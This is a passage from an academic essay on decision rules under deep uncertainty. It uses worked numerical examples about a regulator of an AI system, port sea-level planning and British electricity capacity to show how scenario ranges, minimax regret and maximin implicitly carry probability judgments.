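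Scenario discovery then identified three conditions that together best described the futures in which protection pays: the sea rises abruptly and soon, local storminess increases significantly, and the terminal lasts at least 50 years. Lempert calculates that a risk-neutral port should consider paying for protection if it believes the probability of all three holding is more than 7%.

The next step was to compare this threshold with the evidence. Two expert assessments implied a probability of 14% to 16% for the abrupt rise. Dividing the 7% threshold by these figures shows that the other two conditions would need a joint probability of about 44% to 50%. (Lempert gives roughly 67%, but that is about the probability each condition would need separately if the two were independent and equally likely.) The port had never kept a terminal for 50 years, and the available studies did not support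 a high probability of much stormier seas. Lempert concludes that the port could reasonably decline the protection. Protection might be worthwhile for another of its assets, a road crossing.

He used evidence here rather than the sample, and the choice matters. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018) lists the sampled ranges. Lifetimes ran from 30 to 100 years, so an even sample puts 71% of them at 50 years or more. The measure of storminess ran from 517 to 569 millimetres, and 69% of that range is above the critical value of 533. Both conditions therefore hold in about 49% of evenly sampled futures, and an analyst who read the sample as a forecast would have thought protection roughly worth its cost.

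The 7% threshold still depends on the sampling plan. Lempert calculated it by sorting the sampled futures into those that meet the three conditions and those that do not, and weighting the futures within each group equally. The regulator can do the same with the condition that the probability of danger is above 12%, comparing how much Restrict saves on average when the condition holds with how much it wastes on average when it does not.

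| | Even sample | Logarithmic sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving if danger is above 12% | 46.0 | 31.5 |
| Average waste if danger is 12% or less | 3.95 | 7.5 |
| Probability of the condition at which Restrict breaks even | 8% | 19% |

A regulator who thought the condition had a probability of 15% would restrict after sampling evenly but proceed after sampling logarithmically. Lempert says that analysts can state such thresholds with high confidence even when the uncertainty is deep. They can be that confident that protection pays if the sea level, storms and lifetime take certain values. They can be less confident in the 7%, because it also depends on how likely they judge the futures within each group to be.

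Sriver and colleagues compared this method with a full probabilistic analysis of the same investment and found that the two led to similar recommendations. They think the advantage of Robust Decision Making lies in the information it provides and in how it involves decision makers. Some versions of the method start from a best-estimate probability distribution. One of the two definitions of robustness that Lempert cites favours a policy that is close to optimal under that distribution and satisfactory under many others.

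### Framing without ranking

Defenders can reply that this criticism treats Robust Decision Making as a decision rule, which it was never meant to be. In a 2006 paper that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, Lempert and three co-authors wrote that the method "does not determine the best strategy". Its purpose is to reduce a complicated problem to a few tradeoffs for people to consider.

Helgeson develops this defence by arguing that methods for deep uncertainty mainly help to construct the complete table of options, states and results that decision theorists usually take as given when they ask which option to choose. One of his examples concerns the reservoirs that supply Boston. Analysts worked out under which combinations of warming and changes in rainfall the existing reservoirs would fully meet demand in fewer than 95% of years. Without using probabilities, they could then draw a line between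 future climates that were "too dry" and those that were "wet enough". Climate scientists had to estimate only the probability that the climate would fall on the dry side, which is easier than producing a detailed forecast.

This is the strongest defence of the method, because the line would be in the same place however the analysts sampled. The same is true of the regulator's finding that Proceed meets a ceiling of 12 up to a probability of 12%. The defence is weaker for problems like the Californian one, where no simple line exists and analysts choose among imperfect boxes by their coverage and density. Helgeson also points out that simple categories lose detail, since "too dry" includes both mild and severe shortages. The categories are also designed around one plan and may be less suitable for judging its rivals, though analysts can repeat the exercise for each plan.

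Postponing estimates of the odds can also help people think. Lempert reports that port staff engaged with the analysis partly because they could examine their terminals' vulnerability before having to say whether extreme sea levels were likely. An official who fears that a high estimate will commit her to an expensive policy may be more honest if she sees the consequences first. But she may also be tempted to adjust her estimate to suit the policy she prefers, since she now knows which side of 7% it has to fall on.

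Mogensen and Thorstad accept that much of Robust Decision Making is about framing decisions, but deny that framing is cleanly separable from choosing. Analysts who decide which information to emphasise must assume something about what makes a decision good. Lempert has written that robustness and satisficing are particularly appropriate criteria under deep uncertainty, which is advice about how to choose.

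If the regulator uses the method only to find where each option fails, she learns that Proceed and Rebuild both meet a ceiling of 29 at probabilities from 5% to 29%. In that range she needs another reason to prefer one, such as a judgment about whether danger is more or less likely than 25%. If she picks the option that succeeds in more of the sampled futures, the analyst who designed the sample has in effect made that judgment for her, perhaps without either of them noticing.

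## Do the limits of a scenario range express a probability judgment?

Every worst-case rule needs a set of cases. Minimax and minimax regret need a list of states, maxmin expected utility needs a credal set, and Robust Decision Making needs ranges to sample from. Someone has to leave cases out, because almost any policy ends in disaster in some imaginable future.

Leaving a case out has the same effect on the calculation as giving it zero probability, but the planner may not believe it is impossible. She may think it too unlikely to affect the decision, or nobody may have had time to model it.

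Suppose the regulator again sets the strictness *s* of her rules from 0 to 1. The rules cost 10*s* whether the system is safe or dangerous, and a dangerous system adds a loss of *L*(1 − *s*)². Under minimax regret, her choice depends on the largest *L* on her list. The last column gives the probability she would have to assign to that loss, with a safe system as the only alternative, for the same strictness to minimise expected cost.

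| Largest *L* on her list | Strictness she chooses | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.6% |

She might stop at 100 because she thinks a loss of 1,000 is too unlikely to matter. Someone who minimised expected cost and gave the loss of 100 a 16% probability would also choose 0.69. Adding a 0.1% chance of the larger loss would raise this only to 0.71, but a 1% chance would raise it to 0.81. Her reason therefore holds if she puts the probability of the larger loss at around 0.1% or lower, which is a rough probability judgment.

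If she lists the larger loss, she chooses 0.90 whether she thinks its probability is one in a hundred or one in a million. The decision to list a case can therefore matter more than any later step.

### How few scenarios decide

Once the regulator lists a loss of 1,000, the loss of 100 no longer affects her choice. At a strictness of 0.90, her regret is about 9 in each of the two extreme cases and 0.25 in the middle one. She could add fifty more scenarios between the extremes and still choose 0.90.

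The third lemma of Anderson and Zachary shows how general this is. It concerns a planner who sets *n* quantities, each of which can vary continuously, and it has three conditions:

- The possible decisions form a convex set.
- In each scenario, the decisions that cost no more than any given amount also form a convex set. (Mathematicians call such costs quasiconvex.)
- Every shorter list of scenarios has exactly one minimax decision.

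Then some set of at most *n* + 1 scenarios gives the same decision as the full list. The lemma also covers minimax regret if the regrets meet the conditions.

When the regulator chooses only how strict to make the rules, two scenarios are enough to determine her choice. At the strictness she chooses, tightening the rules raises one of the two largest regrets and lowers the other. If it raised both, she could reduce both by relaxing the rules. Other scenarios matter only if their regrets at that strictness become larger than these two. When she chooses two quantities, it may take three scenarios to ensure that no change would reduce all the largest regrets.

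Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, had already proved this for a single quantity. He concluded that planners must identify the two scenarios that determine the decision and ask whether they are reasonable. Anderson and Zachary go further, arguing that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities in this way often end up with a "similarly arbitrary choice of a very small number of specific scenarios".

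The lemma's limit of *n* + 1 does not hold for decisions to build or not build. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects and five scenarios, in which removing any one scenario changes which projects the planner selects. The number of scenarios that affect the choice therefore exceeds the lemma's limit, but this hardly helps a planner who is unsure which scenarios to include.

As a compromise, they suggest that a planner can attach each extreme scenario to a less extreme "core" scenario and require only that the extreme one be no more likely. She then chooses the decision that minimizes the largest expected regret across all priors that meet this condition. If the regulator treats the loss of 1,000 as an extreme version of the loss of 100, her strictness falls from 0.90 to 0.87. If she also judges the larger loss to be at most a tenth as likely as the smaller one, strictness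 falls to 0.77. This approach relies on judgments of likelihood, and in this example the weak judgment that the larger loss is no more likely changes little.

### Electricity for the winter of 2019–20

Britain's electricity system operator recommends each year how much generating capacity the government should secure for a future winter. Its 2015 report covered five main scenarios and 14 variations on them, such as a harsher winter or less renewable generation. The operator valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000 and priced each extra megawatt of capacity at £49,000.

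Anderson and Zachary found that minimax regret over all 19 scenarios selects 47.8 gigawatts, and that applying the rule to just two of the 14 variations gives the same figure. The operator could have changed any of the five main scenarios without affecting the result, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

We can work out what odds such a choice implies. An extra megawatt of capacity supplies one more megawatt-hour for every hour of shortage, so it pays for itself if the operator expects at least 49,000/17,000, or about 2.9, hours of shortage. A prior justifies the chosen capacity if the average shortage under that prior equals this break-even number of hours.

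In the operator's data, shortages fall roughly exponentially as capacity rises. Suppose they fall at the same rate in every scenario, and that at any given capacity, the scenario with the highest demand for capacity produces *k* times as many hours of shortage as the one with the lowest. Minimax regret selects the capacity at which these two scenarios have equal regret. Someone who considered only these two would choose the same capacity if she gave the high one a probability of

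1/ln *k* − 1/(*k* − 1).

| *k* | Implied probability of the high scenario | Hours of shortage in a scenario midway between them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 21% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 14% | 0.6 |

The implied probability depends only on the distance between the extremes, not on evidence about which is likelier. A planner who was sure of the midway scenario would stop buying capacity at 2.9 hours of shortage. As the last column shows, she buys more under minimax regret, and the excess grows as the range widens, even if it widens equally in both directions.

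These priors cover only two scenarios, and many priors over all 19 would justify the same capacity. Minimax regret again differs from equal weighting. If the two extremes each had a probability of 50%, minimising expected cost would lead to even more capacity.

### Sizing a set by probability

Engineers who use robust optimisation look for plans that work for every value in a set of possible values, and they often choose the size of the set with a probability in mind. Suppose a factory depends on 200 suppliers, each of which may deliver up to one tonne more or less than promised. The factory needs a reserve of 200 tonnes to cover the worst case. But it is unlikely that all 200 suppliers will fall short by the full tonne, so Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a "budget of uncertainty", which limits how many quantities can take their worst values at once.

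If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, a budget of about

1 + *z*√*n*

is enough for *n* quantities, where *z* is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with the accepted chance of failure. For a 1% chance, *z* is 2.33, so 200 suppliers require a budget of about 34. The factory holds 34 tonnes instead of 200. For a 0.1% chance it would hold about 45.

In the riskiest case, each supplier is equally likely to be a full tonne over or a full tonne under. The total error then has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 tonnes, so the probability of a shortfall of 34 tonnes or more is just under 1%.

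An engineer who sets a budget of 34 has therefore expressed a probability judgment, if she accepts the assumptions. The most important assumption is that the suppliers' errors are independent. If one storm affected every supplier equally, and the common error was equally likely to be anything from a tonne under to a tonne over, the reserve would fail more than 40% of the time. The limit of one tonne per supplier is also a judgment, and the formula does not supply it.

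Statisticians can use a confidence level to set the size of a credal set. Suppose the regulator has inspected 30 randomly chosen systems and found none dangerous. A 95% confidence range for the share that are dangerous runs from zero to 9.5%, and a 99% range runs from zero to 14.2%. With the original costs of Proceed and Restrict, a maxmin chooser proceeds under the first range and restricts under the second, switching at a confidence level of 95.8%.

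This 95% confidence level means that the method would produce a range containing the true share in at least 95% of repeated samples, not that the true share has a 95% probability of lying in this particular range. The regulator can therefore use it without a prior. But she still has to choose between 95% and 99%, and in this example that choice alone determines whether she picks the cautious policy or the risky one. Xiong and colleagues instead search for the plan that meets its budget at the highest confidence level, but this only postpones the choice, because somebody must still decide whether the level reached is high enough.

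The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a test for people who fear that their model is slightly wrong. It measures how often someone with the available data would confuse the model with a given alternative. The detection-error probability is the average of two error rates, the rate of choosing the alternative when the model is true and the rate of choosing the model when the alternative is true. It is 50% if the two are indistinguishable with the available data and approaches zero as they become easy to distinguish. The decision-maker guards only against alternatives whose detection-error probability is above some floor.

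Suppose the regulator's model puts the share of dangerous systems at 2%, and she can inspect 40 of them. To test this against an alternative of 10%, she should reject her model if she finds three or more dangerous systems. She will wrongly reject it about 5% of the time if the share is 2%, and wrongly keep it about 22% of the time if the share is 10%. The detection-error probability is the average of these two error rates, about 13%. If her floor for this probability is 20%, her set stops at a share of about 7%, and she proceeds. If her floor is 10%, the set extends to about 11%, and she restricts.

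The test measures how hard an alternative would be to rule out. An alternative can pass because the regulator has little data, even if she has good reasons to find it absurd. The test is therefore more neutral than a direct estimate of likelihood. It is not perfectly neutral, because averaging the two error rates gives the same result as assuming that both models are equally likely. The set of alternatives that pass also shrinks as data accumulate, whereas a list of scenarios changes only if somebody revises it.

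### Can a limit say nothing about likelihood?

A defender of worst-case rules can accept all this and still deny that every scenario set implies a probability judgment. A set may exclude only what the evidence rules out. For example, a power cable cannot carry more than its physical limit, and no share of systems can exceed 100%. Someone who ends the range at such a limit has a belief about what is possible, but she need not judge some scenarios within the range more likely than others.

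The limits of a scenario set can also reflect an agreed goal. According to Anderson and Zachary, the core scenarios in the British operator's more recent work describe different ways for the country to reach net zero emissions by 2050. Planners worked backwards from that goal, so they left out futures in which Britain misses it. This omission does not imply that they thought such futures unlikely.

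I think this defence succeeds as a claim about what planners believe, but it does less to justify their decisions. Capacity chosen from those scenarios is suitable if the country meets its target, and a minister who buys it without looking further acts as if missing the target had no weight. She can avoid this by treating the result as conditional on meeting the target, but then she needs another basis for deciding how much to protect against missing it.

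The limit of a planner's scenario range depends on likelihood if she would add an excluded scenario on learning that its probability was 5% rather than one in a million, even if she doesn't describe the limit that way. It does not depend on likelihood if she would add the scenario only after learning that it was physically possible, or after the other parties agreed to consider it.

By this test, "plausible" has no single meaning in practice. In the Port of Los Angeles study, analysts sampled terminal lifetimes from 30 to 100 years, although the port had never kept a terminal for even 50 years. People who argue for precaution against "realistic" threats also have to decide what "realistic" covers.

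The British electricity reports offer a longer record because independent experts review them each year for the government. The EMR Panel's *Final Report on National Grid's ECR* suggested minimax regret because each scenario and variation had produced a different capacity, and somebody had to choose among them. The later *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2015), by the EMR Panel of Technical Experts, described the method as a choice among equally probable options and repeated earlier advice to take account of any information about relative likelihood. The operator had tried weighting the scenarios and found that it made no material difference that year.

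The EMR Panel of Technical Experts objected in particular to how the operator treated extreme weather. The operator can estimate from historical records how often severe winters occur, yet it treated them like scenarios whose probabilities nobody knew. The official reliability standard, three hours of expected shortage a year, is already an average that includes bad winters. The panel therefore feared that a separate scenario for severe weather might count the same risk twice, though it did not claim that this had happened. The operator replied that shortages might come in clusters and that extra capacity would protect against a bad year. This is a reason to be cautious about severe winters, but not a reason to ignore their known frequency.

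In 2021 the reviewers again questioned how extreme the two deciding scenarios were, according to Anderson and Zachary. The complaint makes sense if the reviewers expected scenarios to be likely enough to be worth protecting against. If including a scenario implied nothing about its likelihood, it would be hard to see why an extreme one should worry anyone, since minimax regret is supposed to guard against extremes.

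The choice of scenarios also gives power to whoever makes it. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) observes that a blackout would damage the operator's reputation, while the operator pays nothing for surplus capacity, so it has a reason to prefer caution. The experts have no evidence that it has substantially exploited this position. But when two scenarios determine the answer, the operator could change it by influencing only one of them.

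The operator is now moving away from lists of scenarios. By 2026 it was simulating many outcomes from probability distributions and keeping fewer separate scenarios for minimax regret. With the shorter list, the method produced a lower capacity figure than the operator thought necessary to maintain the reliability of earlier years. The operator therefore added a "risk premium" of 0.4 gigawatts, bringing its recommendation for the 2027–28 top-up auction to 5.0 gigawatts. This is good evidence that earlier recommendations were cautious partly because the lists were longer.

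The Panel of Technical Experts infer from past decisions that the operator and ministers have wanted more security than the official standard requires, and they urge the government to review the standard. But the extra capacity alone does not show whether ministers dislike blackouts more than the standard assumes or think high demand is more likely. It could also result from scenarios that nobody chose with either the harm of blackouts or the likelihood of high demand in mind.

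The experts have proposed that the operator use distributions for demand, equipment failures and weather, which it can estimate statistically, and keep separate scenarios for structural changes and special events, such as major projects that fail to deliver. Worst-case analysis would then apply only where its defenders have the strongest argument for it. This division may not last, because in 2026 the operator also asked experts to assess the uncertainty of structural changes. The experts now say that much depends on one quantile, the level of peak demand that has a 10% chance of being exceeded.

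## When is planning for the worst case reasonable?

A planner who has settled on a list of scenarios must still decide whether the worst one should determine her choice. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) says that maximin, which is minimax applied to utilities instead of costs, is clearly not a suitable general guide to choice under uncertainty. He uses it for one unusual, imagined decision, in which people must agree on principles of justice without knowing what place they will have in society. He argues that they would choose principles that protect whoever ends up worst off.

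Rawls borrows from William Fellner's book *Probability and Profit* a list of three features that make maximin plausible:

- The chooser cannot know the likelihoods, or has reason to discount any estimate of them heavily.
- She cares little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
- The options she rejects have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned this list into a precautionary principle in 2006. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes his example. With the first of two options you either receive $100 or are shot, and with the second you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Gardiner argues that if you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second. He also requires threats to be in some sense "realistic". He thinks climate change meets all these conditions, because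 its probabilities are unreliable, its effects may be catastrophic and the cost of stabilising emissions is manageable.

### Unknown likelihoods

The first condition is about the quality of the evidence, but a regulator applying it may still have to judge how likely danger is, because evidence is usually poor only to a degree. Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty, where nobody can say anything about a probability, from bounded uncertainty, where people can say only that it lies between two limits. He thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation.

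When the uncertainty is bounded, knowing the bounds can be enough to settle the decision. In one of Sunstein's examples, the probability of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, and nobody knows where in that range it lies. With the regulator's original costs, the break-even probability is 10%, so restricting is a mistake throughout the range. If a dangerous system would cost 100,000 instead of 100, the break-even probability is 0.01%, so restricting is right throughout the range.

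The regulator therefore has to decide whether she can rule out probabilities of danger above the break-even point. This is a judgment of likelihood, but a weak one, because she only has to say that she cannot rule out a 10% chance of danger, not that the chance is 10%.

Some economists deny that anyone meets the first condition. Milton Friedman, following Savage, thought we could treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability. Sunstein agrees that we can calculate probabilities from people's choices, but adds that we could do the same for his two Labradors, who make decisions about cars and strangers. These probabilities give neither the dogs nor a regulator any information about the objective odds.

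Rawls also discounts estimates because a fundamental decision needs to be justified to others. A regulator might privately guess that the chance of danger is 2% and still consider the guess too poorly supported to offer to people whose lives depend on her decision. Her judgment is about what she owes them, and she can make it without deciding whether 2% is too high or too low.

### Small gains and unacceptable losses

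The second and third conditions are about value. Suppose caution gives up a gain *g* if things go well and avoids a loss *L* if they go badly. The break-even probability of the bad state is then *g*/(*g* + *L*). The second condition makes *g* small and the third makes *L* large, so each lowers the break-even probability.

| Gain given up | Loss avoided | Probabilities of the bad state that justify caution |
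|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10% to 100% |
| 1 | 90 | 1.1% to 100% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% to 100% |
| 0 | any | 0 to 100% |

The first row shows the regulator's original choice. In the third row, she can defend caution to anyone who puts the chance of danger at one in 10,000 or more, so people who disagree widely about the odds can support the same policy. In the last row, she doesn't need to judge how likely danger is, because caution is never worse than the alternative.

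She doesn't need maximin in the last row either. Sunstein reports the objection that the argument for maximin then becomes trivial, since people should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing to do so. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* similarly criticizes complex solutions to problems that the author has already assumed away. The objection is fair when the gain is exactly zero. In the middle rows, the conditions are still useful because they show the regulator that a wide range of estimates would lead to the same choice.

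Rawls discusses a case where these conditions fail. One option yields 0 in the first state and *n* in the second, and the other yields 1/*n* in the first and 1 in the second. Maximin selects the second option for every whole number *n*. Rawls accepts that this choice may be reasonable when *n* is small but must become irrational at some point. If the figures are utilities, the second option has the higher expected utility only if the first state has a probability of at least 67% when *n* is 2, 98.9% when *n* is 10, and 99.99% when *n* is 100. As *n* grows, the guaranteed minimum approaches zero, while the gain forgone keeps growing. Rawls replies that his principle of justice was never meant for such abstract possibilities.

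Sunstein suggests that regulators make a rough comparison of this kind before using maximin. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin selects the ban. If these are the only two possibilities, the ban has the higher expected value only when the worst case is more than 99.5% likely. Sunstein says regulators might reject maximin here, and in similar cases might even prefer maximax, which selects the option with the best possible outcome. He says they can make this comparison without reliable information about probabilities. That is nearly right, since a regulator who allows the technology has to believe only that the loss is not almost certain.

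But somebody must still estimate *g* and *L*, and those estimates can contain forecasts. Gardiner counted genetically modified crops among the good cases for his principle, but Sunstein objects that restricting them could deprive very poor people of a cheap source of nutrition. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster defended maximin for decisions about nuclear power, provided that the alternatives had equally good best outcomes. He also dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options", and Sunstein asks what implicit probability judgment lay behind that sentence. Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst cases of artificial intelligence would forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so AI would fail the second condition. People who disagree with him may value health and money as he does but expect smaller gains.

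### Realistic threats

Gardiner's fourth condition is meant to exclude far-fetched catastrophes. But Sunstein points out that if we can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic, we can assign it some probability after all, if only by calling its likelihood trivial. The condition therefore seems to need at least a lower limit on probability.

It is hard to find one probability limit that suits every decision. Suppose the regulator ignores threats with a probability below 1%, and a precaution that costs 10 would prevent the whole loss. She then takes the precaution against a 5% chance of losing 100, although it is worth its cost only if the probability is above 10%. She doesn't take it against a 0.5% chance of losing 10,000, although it is worth its cost whenever the probability is above 0.1%. She could avoid both mistakes by lowering the limit as the stakes rise, but the only limit that avoids them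 in every case is the break-even probability, and using that limit means minimising expected cost.

A defender of Gardiner could instead call a threat realistic if some known mechanism could produce it, however unlikely. But this test may admit a great many threats. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potential catastrophes of unknown probability, and an equal number of lesser hazards with known probabilities from 1% to 90%. It can eliminate any of them, but each is expensive to eliminate. Under maximin, the society pays to eliminate the catastrophes first, and it may have no money left to prevent an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of occurring. A society facing only one credible catastrophe could perhaps avoid asking how likely it was, but a society facing a thousand needs some way to decide which ones to leave alone.

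### The traveller who will not fly

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, a review of Rawls's book, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) attacks Rawls's use of maximin. He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but she would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. Because the worst outcome of flying is death and the worst outcome of staying is a poor job, maximin requires her to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the job in Chicago. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

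He traces the problem to a lack of continuity. As the chance of a crash falls towards zero, it should eventually stop controlling the decision, but under maximin it never does. Suppose the traveller would give up the better job to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, but not to avoid a smaller one. Her refusal to fly then implies a crash probability of at least one in 10,000. Under maximin she would also refuse if she thought the probability was one in a billion.

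Rawls can reply that his conditions exclude this case. The traveller has good evidence about how often planes crash, and she cares a great deal about the difference between the jobs, so only the third condition holds. The second condition matters more to this reply than the first. If the only flight were on a new airline with no safety record, she would not know the odds of a crash, but she might still reasonably go if the job meant enough to her.

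Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when its choices have an expected utility equal or close to the highest available. The break-even figures partly support him, because small gains and large losses make caution the best choice under nearly every prior. However, he judges maximin by expected utility, which requires a prior, and Rawls's chooser has none. She can still know that caution is best at every probability above 0.01%, which is enough if she takes no lower probability seriously. If she does, the second and third conditions are probably not strong enough for her case, and Rawls would not recommend maximin either. For everyday decisions, their advice differs less than the tone of Harsanyi's review suggests.

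Sunstein's 2020 article *Maximin* lists four situations in which regulators might find the rule attractive. In the first, the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In another, they are highly improbable but so bad that eliminating them may be justified by expected value. A third involves "fat tails", where very bad outcomes are more probable than usual. A regulator must judge likelihoods to recognise any of these three, and Sunstein says that conventional cost-benefit analysis may favour the precaution anyway in the first two. The remaining situation, where nobody can assign probabilities, is the only one in which maximin offers something that cost-benefit analysis does not.

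The traveller might also stay for a reason unrelated to unknown odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance, which means giving worse scenarios more attention in general. A risk-avoidant traveller could believe that the chance of a crash is one in a million, weigh it as if it were one in 10,000, and stay in New York. An observer who inferred a probability of one in 10,000 from her refusal would then overstate her estimate a hundredfold. This defence of caution does not require Rawls's first condition, but the traveller needs a probability before she can give it extra weight.

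### When both options could end in disaster

In the example so far, the cautious option has been safe. Sunstein warns that precautions can create uncertain risks of their own, or prevent "miracles", meaning extraordinarily large benefits whose probability is low or unknown. For example, the AI system might be the only means of stopping an epidemic.

| | Neither | System is dangerous | Epidemic that only the system could stop |
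|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Restrict | 10 | 10 | 900 |

Minimax selects Restrict because 900 is less than 1,000. If the harm from the epidemic were 1,100 instead of 900, it would select Proceed. A modest change in one estimate of harm therefore reverses the regulator's policy, and evidence about how likely either disaster is can't change it back unless it rules one of them out. If each disaster would kill everyone and she counts the two as equally bad, minimax favours neither option.

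In the original table, Restrict has the lower expected cost only if the probability of danger is at least 1% plus 0.89 times the probability of the epidemic. The regulator should therefore restrict if danger has a 5% chance and the epidemic 2%, but proceed if danger has a 2% chance and the epidemic 5%. A regulator who follows minimax makes the same choice in both cases.

Rawls's conditions exclude this choice too, because neither option guarantees a minimum she could accept. Critics have called his account of the "satisfactory minimum" imprecise, although Kaufman, defending Rawls, replies that they rely on confused assumptions. On any reasonable account, a loss of 900 would fall below the minimum here. A defender who keeps to the conditions avoids the arbitrary reversal but cannot advise her.

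Sunstein accepts that no simple rule works in the hardest cases and that regulators must use judgment. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that any single principle can capture precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle. Sunstein still thinks it is reasonable to take strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". That is sensible when excessive precautions only waste some money, but in the table they could lead to a loss of 900.

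### More likely, without saying how much

A regulator who cannot assign a probability to either disaster may still be confident that one is more likely than the other. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) uses rankings of this kind, which may leave some pairs of events unranked. Each such ranking corresponds to a set of priors, and one event ranks at least as high as another exactly when every prior in the set makes the first at least as probable as the second. The regulator therefore has a credal set, even though she never stated a probability.

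Sometimes a ranking of probabilities is enough. Suppose restricting did no harm unless the epidemic came. If danger is at least as likely as the epidemic under every prior in her set, Restrict has no higher expected harm than Proceed under any of them, because danger would also do more harm.

With the original cost of 10, the same ranking does not settle the choice, because it is consistent with probabilities that favor either option. If both disasters have a 5% chance, Proceed costs 50 on average and Restrict costs 54.5. If danger has a 5% chance and the epidemic 1%, Proceed still costs 50 but Restrict costs only 18.9. She could settle the choice by adding that danger is at least as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten, since Restrict would then have the lower average cost under every remaining prior. But that comparison sets a lower limit of 10% on the probability of danger,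 even if she never states the figure.

Stewart also examines a precautionary rule that relies on rankings alone. The rule forbids choosing one option over another if it is more likely to end in catastrophe, and permits either if both are equally likely to. He proves that this conflicts with a condition most people would accept, that an option always improves when two of its outcomes swap states so that the better one becomes more likely. Suppose one policy destroys a country if a die lands on 1 to 5 and a city if it lands on 6, while another destroys the city on 1 to 5 and the country on 6. Both are certain to end in catastrophe, so the rule permits either, but the condition requires the second.

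A defender could drop the part of the rule about equal likelihoods and let other considerations decide those cases. Stewart acknowledges this response and proves a similar result for another version of the principle without that part. The rest of the rule also has a problem much like the one Harsanyi found in maximin. It forbids the option that is more likely to end in catastrophe, even if the difference in probability is one in a billion and the safer option is extremely expensive. To decide whether the extra safety is worth its price, the regulator has to know roughly how much more likely catastrophe is without it, and she can't get that from her ranking.

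## What do experiments find when they measure implied odds?

A regulator who judges danger at least as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten has put its probability at 10% or more. Experimenters repeat such comparisons to get more exact figures. They let a person choose between a prize if an uncertain event occurs and the same prize with a known chance, then adjust the known chance until she doesn't care which she gets. That chance is her matching probability for the event.

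*Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2015) used this method in an internet survey of a representative American panel. Each person chose between two boxes, each holding 100 purple and orange balls, and could win $15 if a purple ball came out. Box K held 50 balls of each colour at first, and Box U held an unknown mixture. If she chose Box K, its chance of winning fell to 25% in the next round, and if she chose Box U, it rose to 75%. At most four rounds gave a close estimate of her matching probability. The value she puts on $15 doesn't affect the estimate, because the prize is the same for both boxes.

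If she had a single prior and treated it like a known chance, her matching probabilities for an event and its opposite would add up to 100%. For the maxmin regulator who allows for probabilities of danger from 1% to 15%, they add up to only 86%, like the values of her two tickets. For someone who likes ambiguity, the total can exceed 100%.

A single matching probability does not separate belief from attitude. Somebody who gives 30% for purple may think that Box U holds few purple balls, or may dislike not knowing how many it holds. With boxes, experimenters can appeal to symmetry between the colours. Dimmock and colleagues let 250 people in a further survey change their winning colour, and fewer than 1% did, so 50% is a reasonable benchmark for belief. There is no such symmetry between a safe AI system and a dangerous one, or between a rise and a fall in share prices.

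### Two indices

Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, found a way to measure attitudes without knowing a person's beliefs. The experimenter divides the possibilities into three events, exactly one of which will happen, and measures her matching probability for each event and for each pair of events. If *s* is the average for the single events and *c* is the average for the pairs, the two indices are

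*b* = 1 − *s* − *c*

*a* = 3 × (1/3 − (*c* − *s*)).

The probabilities she assigns to the three events add up to 1, so they average 1/3. Each event belongs to two of the pairs, so the probabilities of the pairs add up to 2 and average 2/3. Anyone who treats her beliefs like known chances therefore scores zero on both indices, even if she is almost sure which event will happen.

The first index, *b*, measures aversion to ambiguity as the average amount by which her matching probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to less than 100%. The second, *a*, measures insensitivity. The average probability of a pair of events is 1/3 higher than that of a single event, and *a* is the share of this difference that is missing from her matching probabilities.

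If *s* is 0.30 and *c* is 0.55, then *b* is 0.15. The pairs exceed the single events by 0.25 instead of 0.33, so she responds to only three quarters of a change in likelihood, and *a* is 0.25.

### From the indices to an interval

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021), in *Belief hedges*, explain how the indices relate to a version of the α-maxmin rule, where α is the weight on the worst prior. In this version, the person has a reference prior *Q* but doubts it to a fixed degree ε. Her credal set contains every prior of the form

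(1 − ε)*Q* + ε*T*,

where *T* can be any prior at all. An event with reference probability *q* then has admissible probabilities from (1 − ε)*q* to (1 − ε)*q* + ε. The indices become *a* = ε and *b* = (2α − 1)ε.

In the example, ε is 25%, so an event with a reference probability of 1/3 has a probability between 25% and 50%. Since *b*/*a* is 0.6, α is (1 + 0.6)/2, or 0.8. These figures reproduce her answers. For a single event, 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% is 30%. For a pair, the range is 50% to 75%, and the same weights give 55%.

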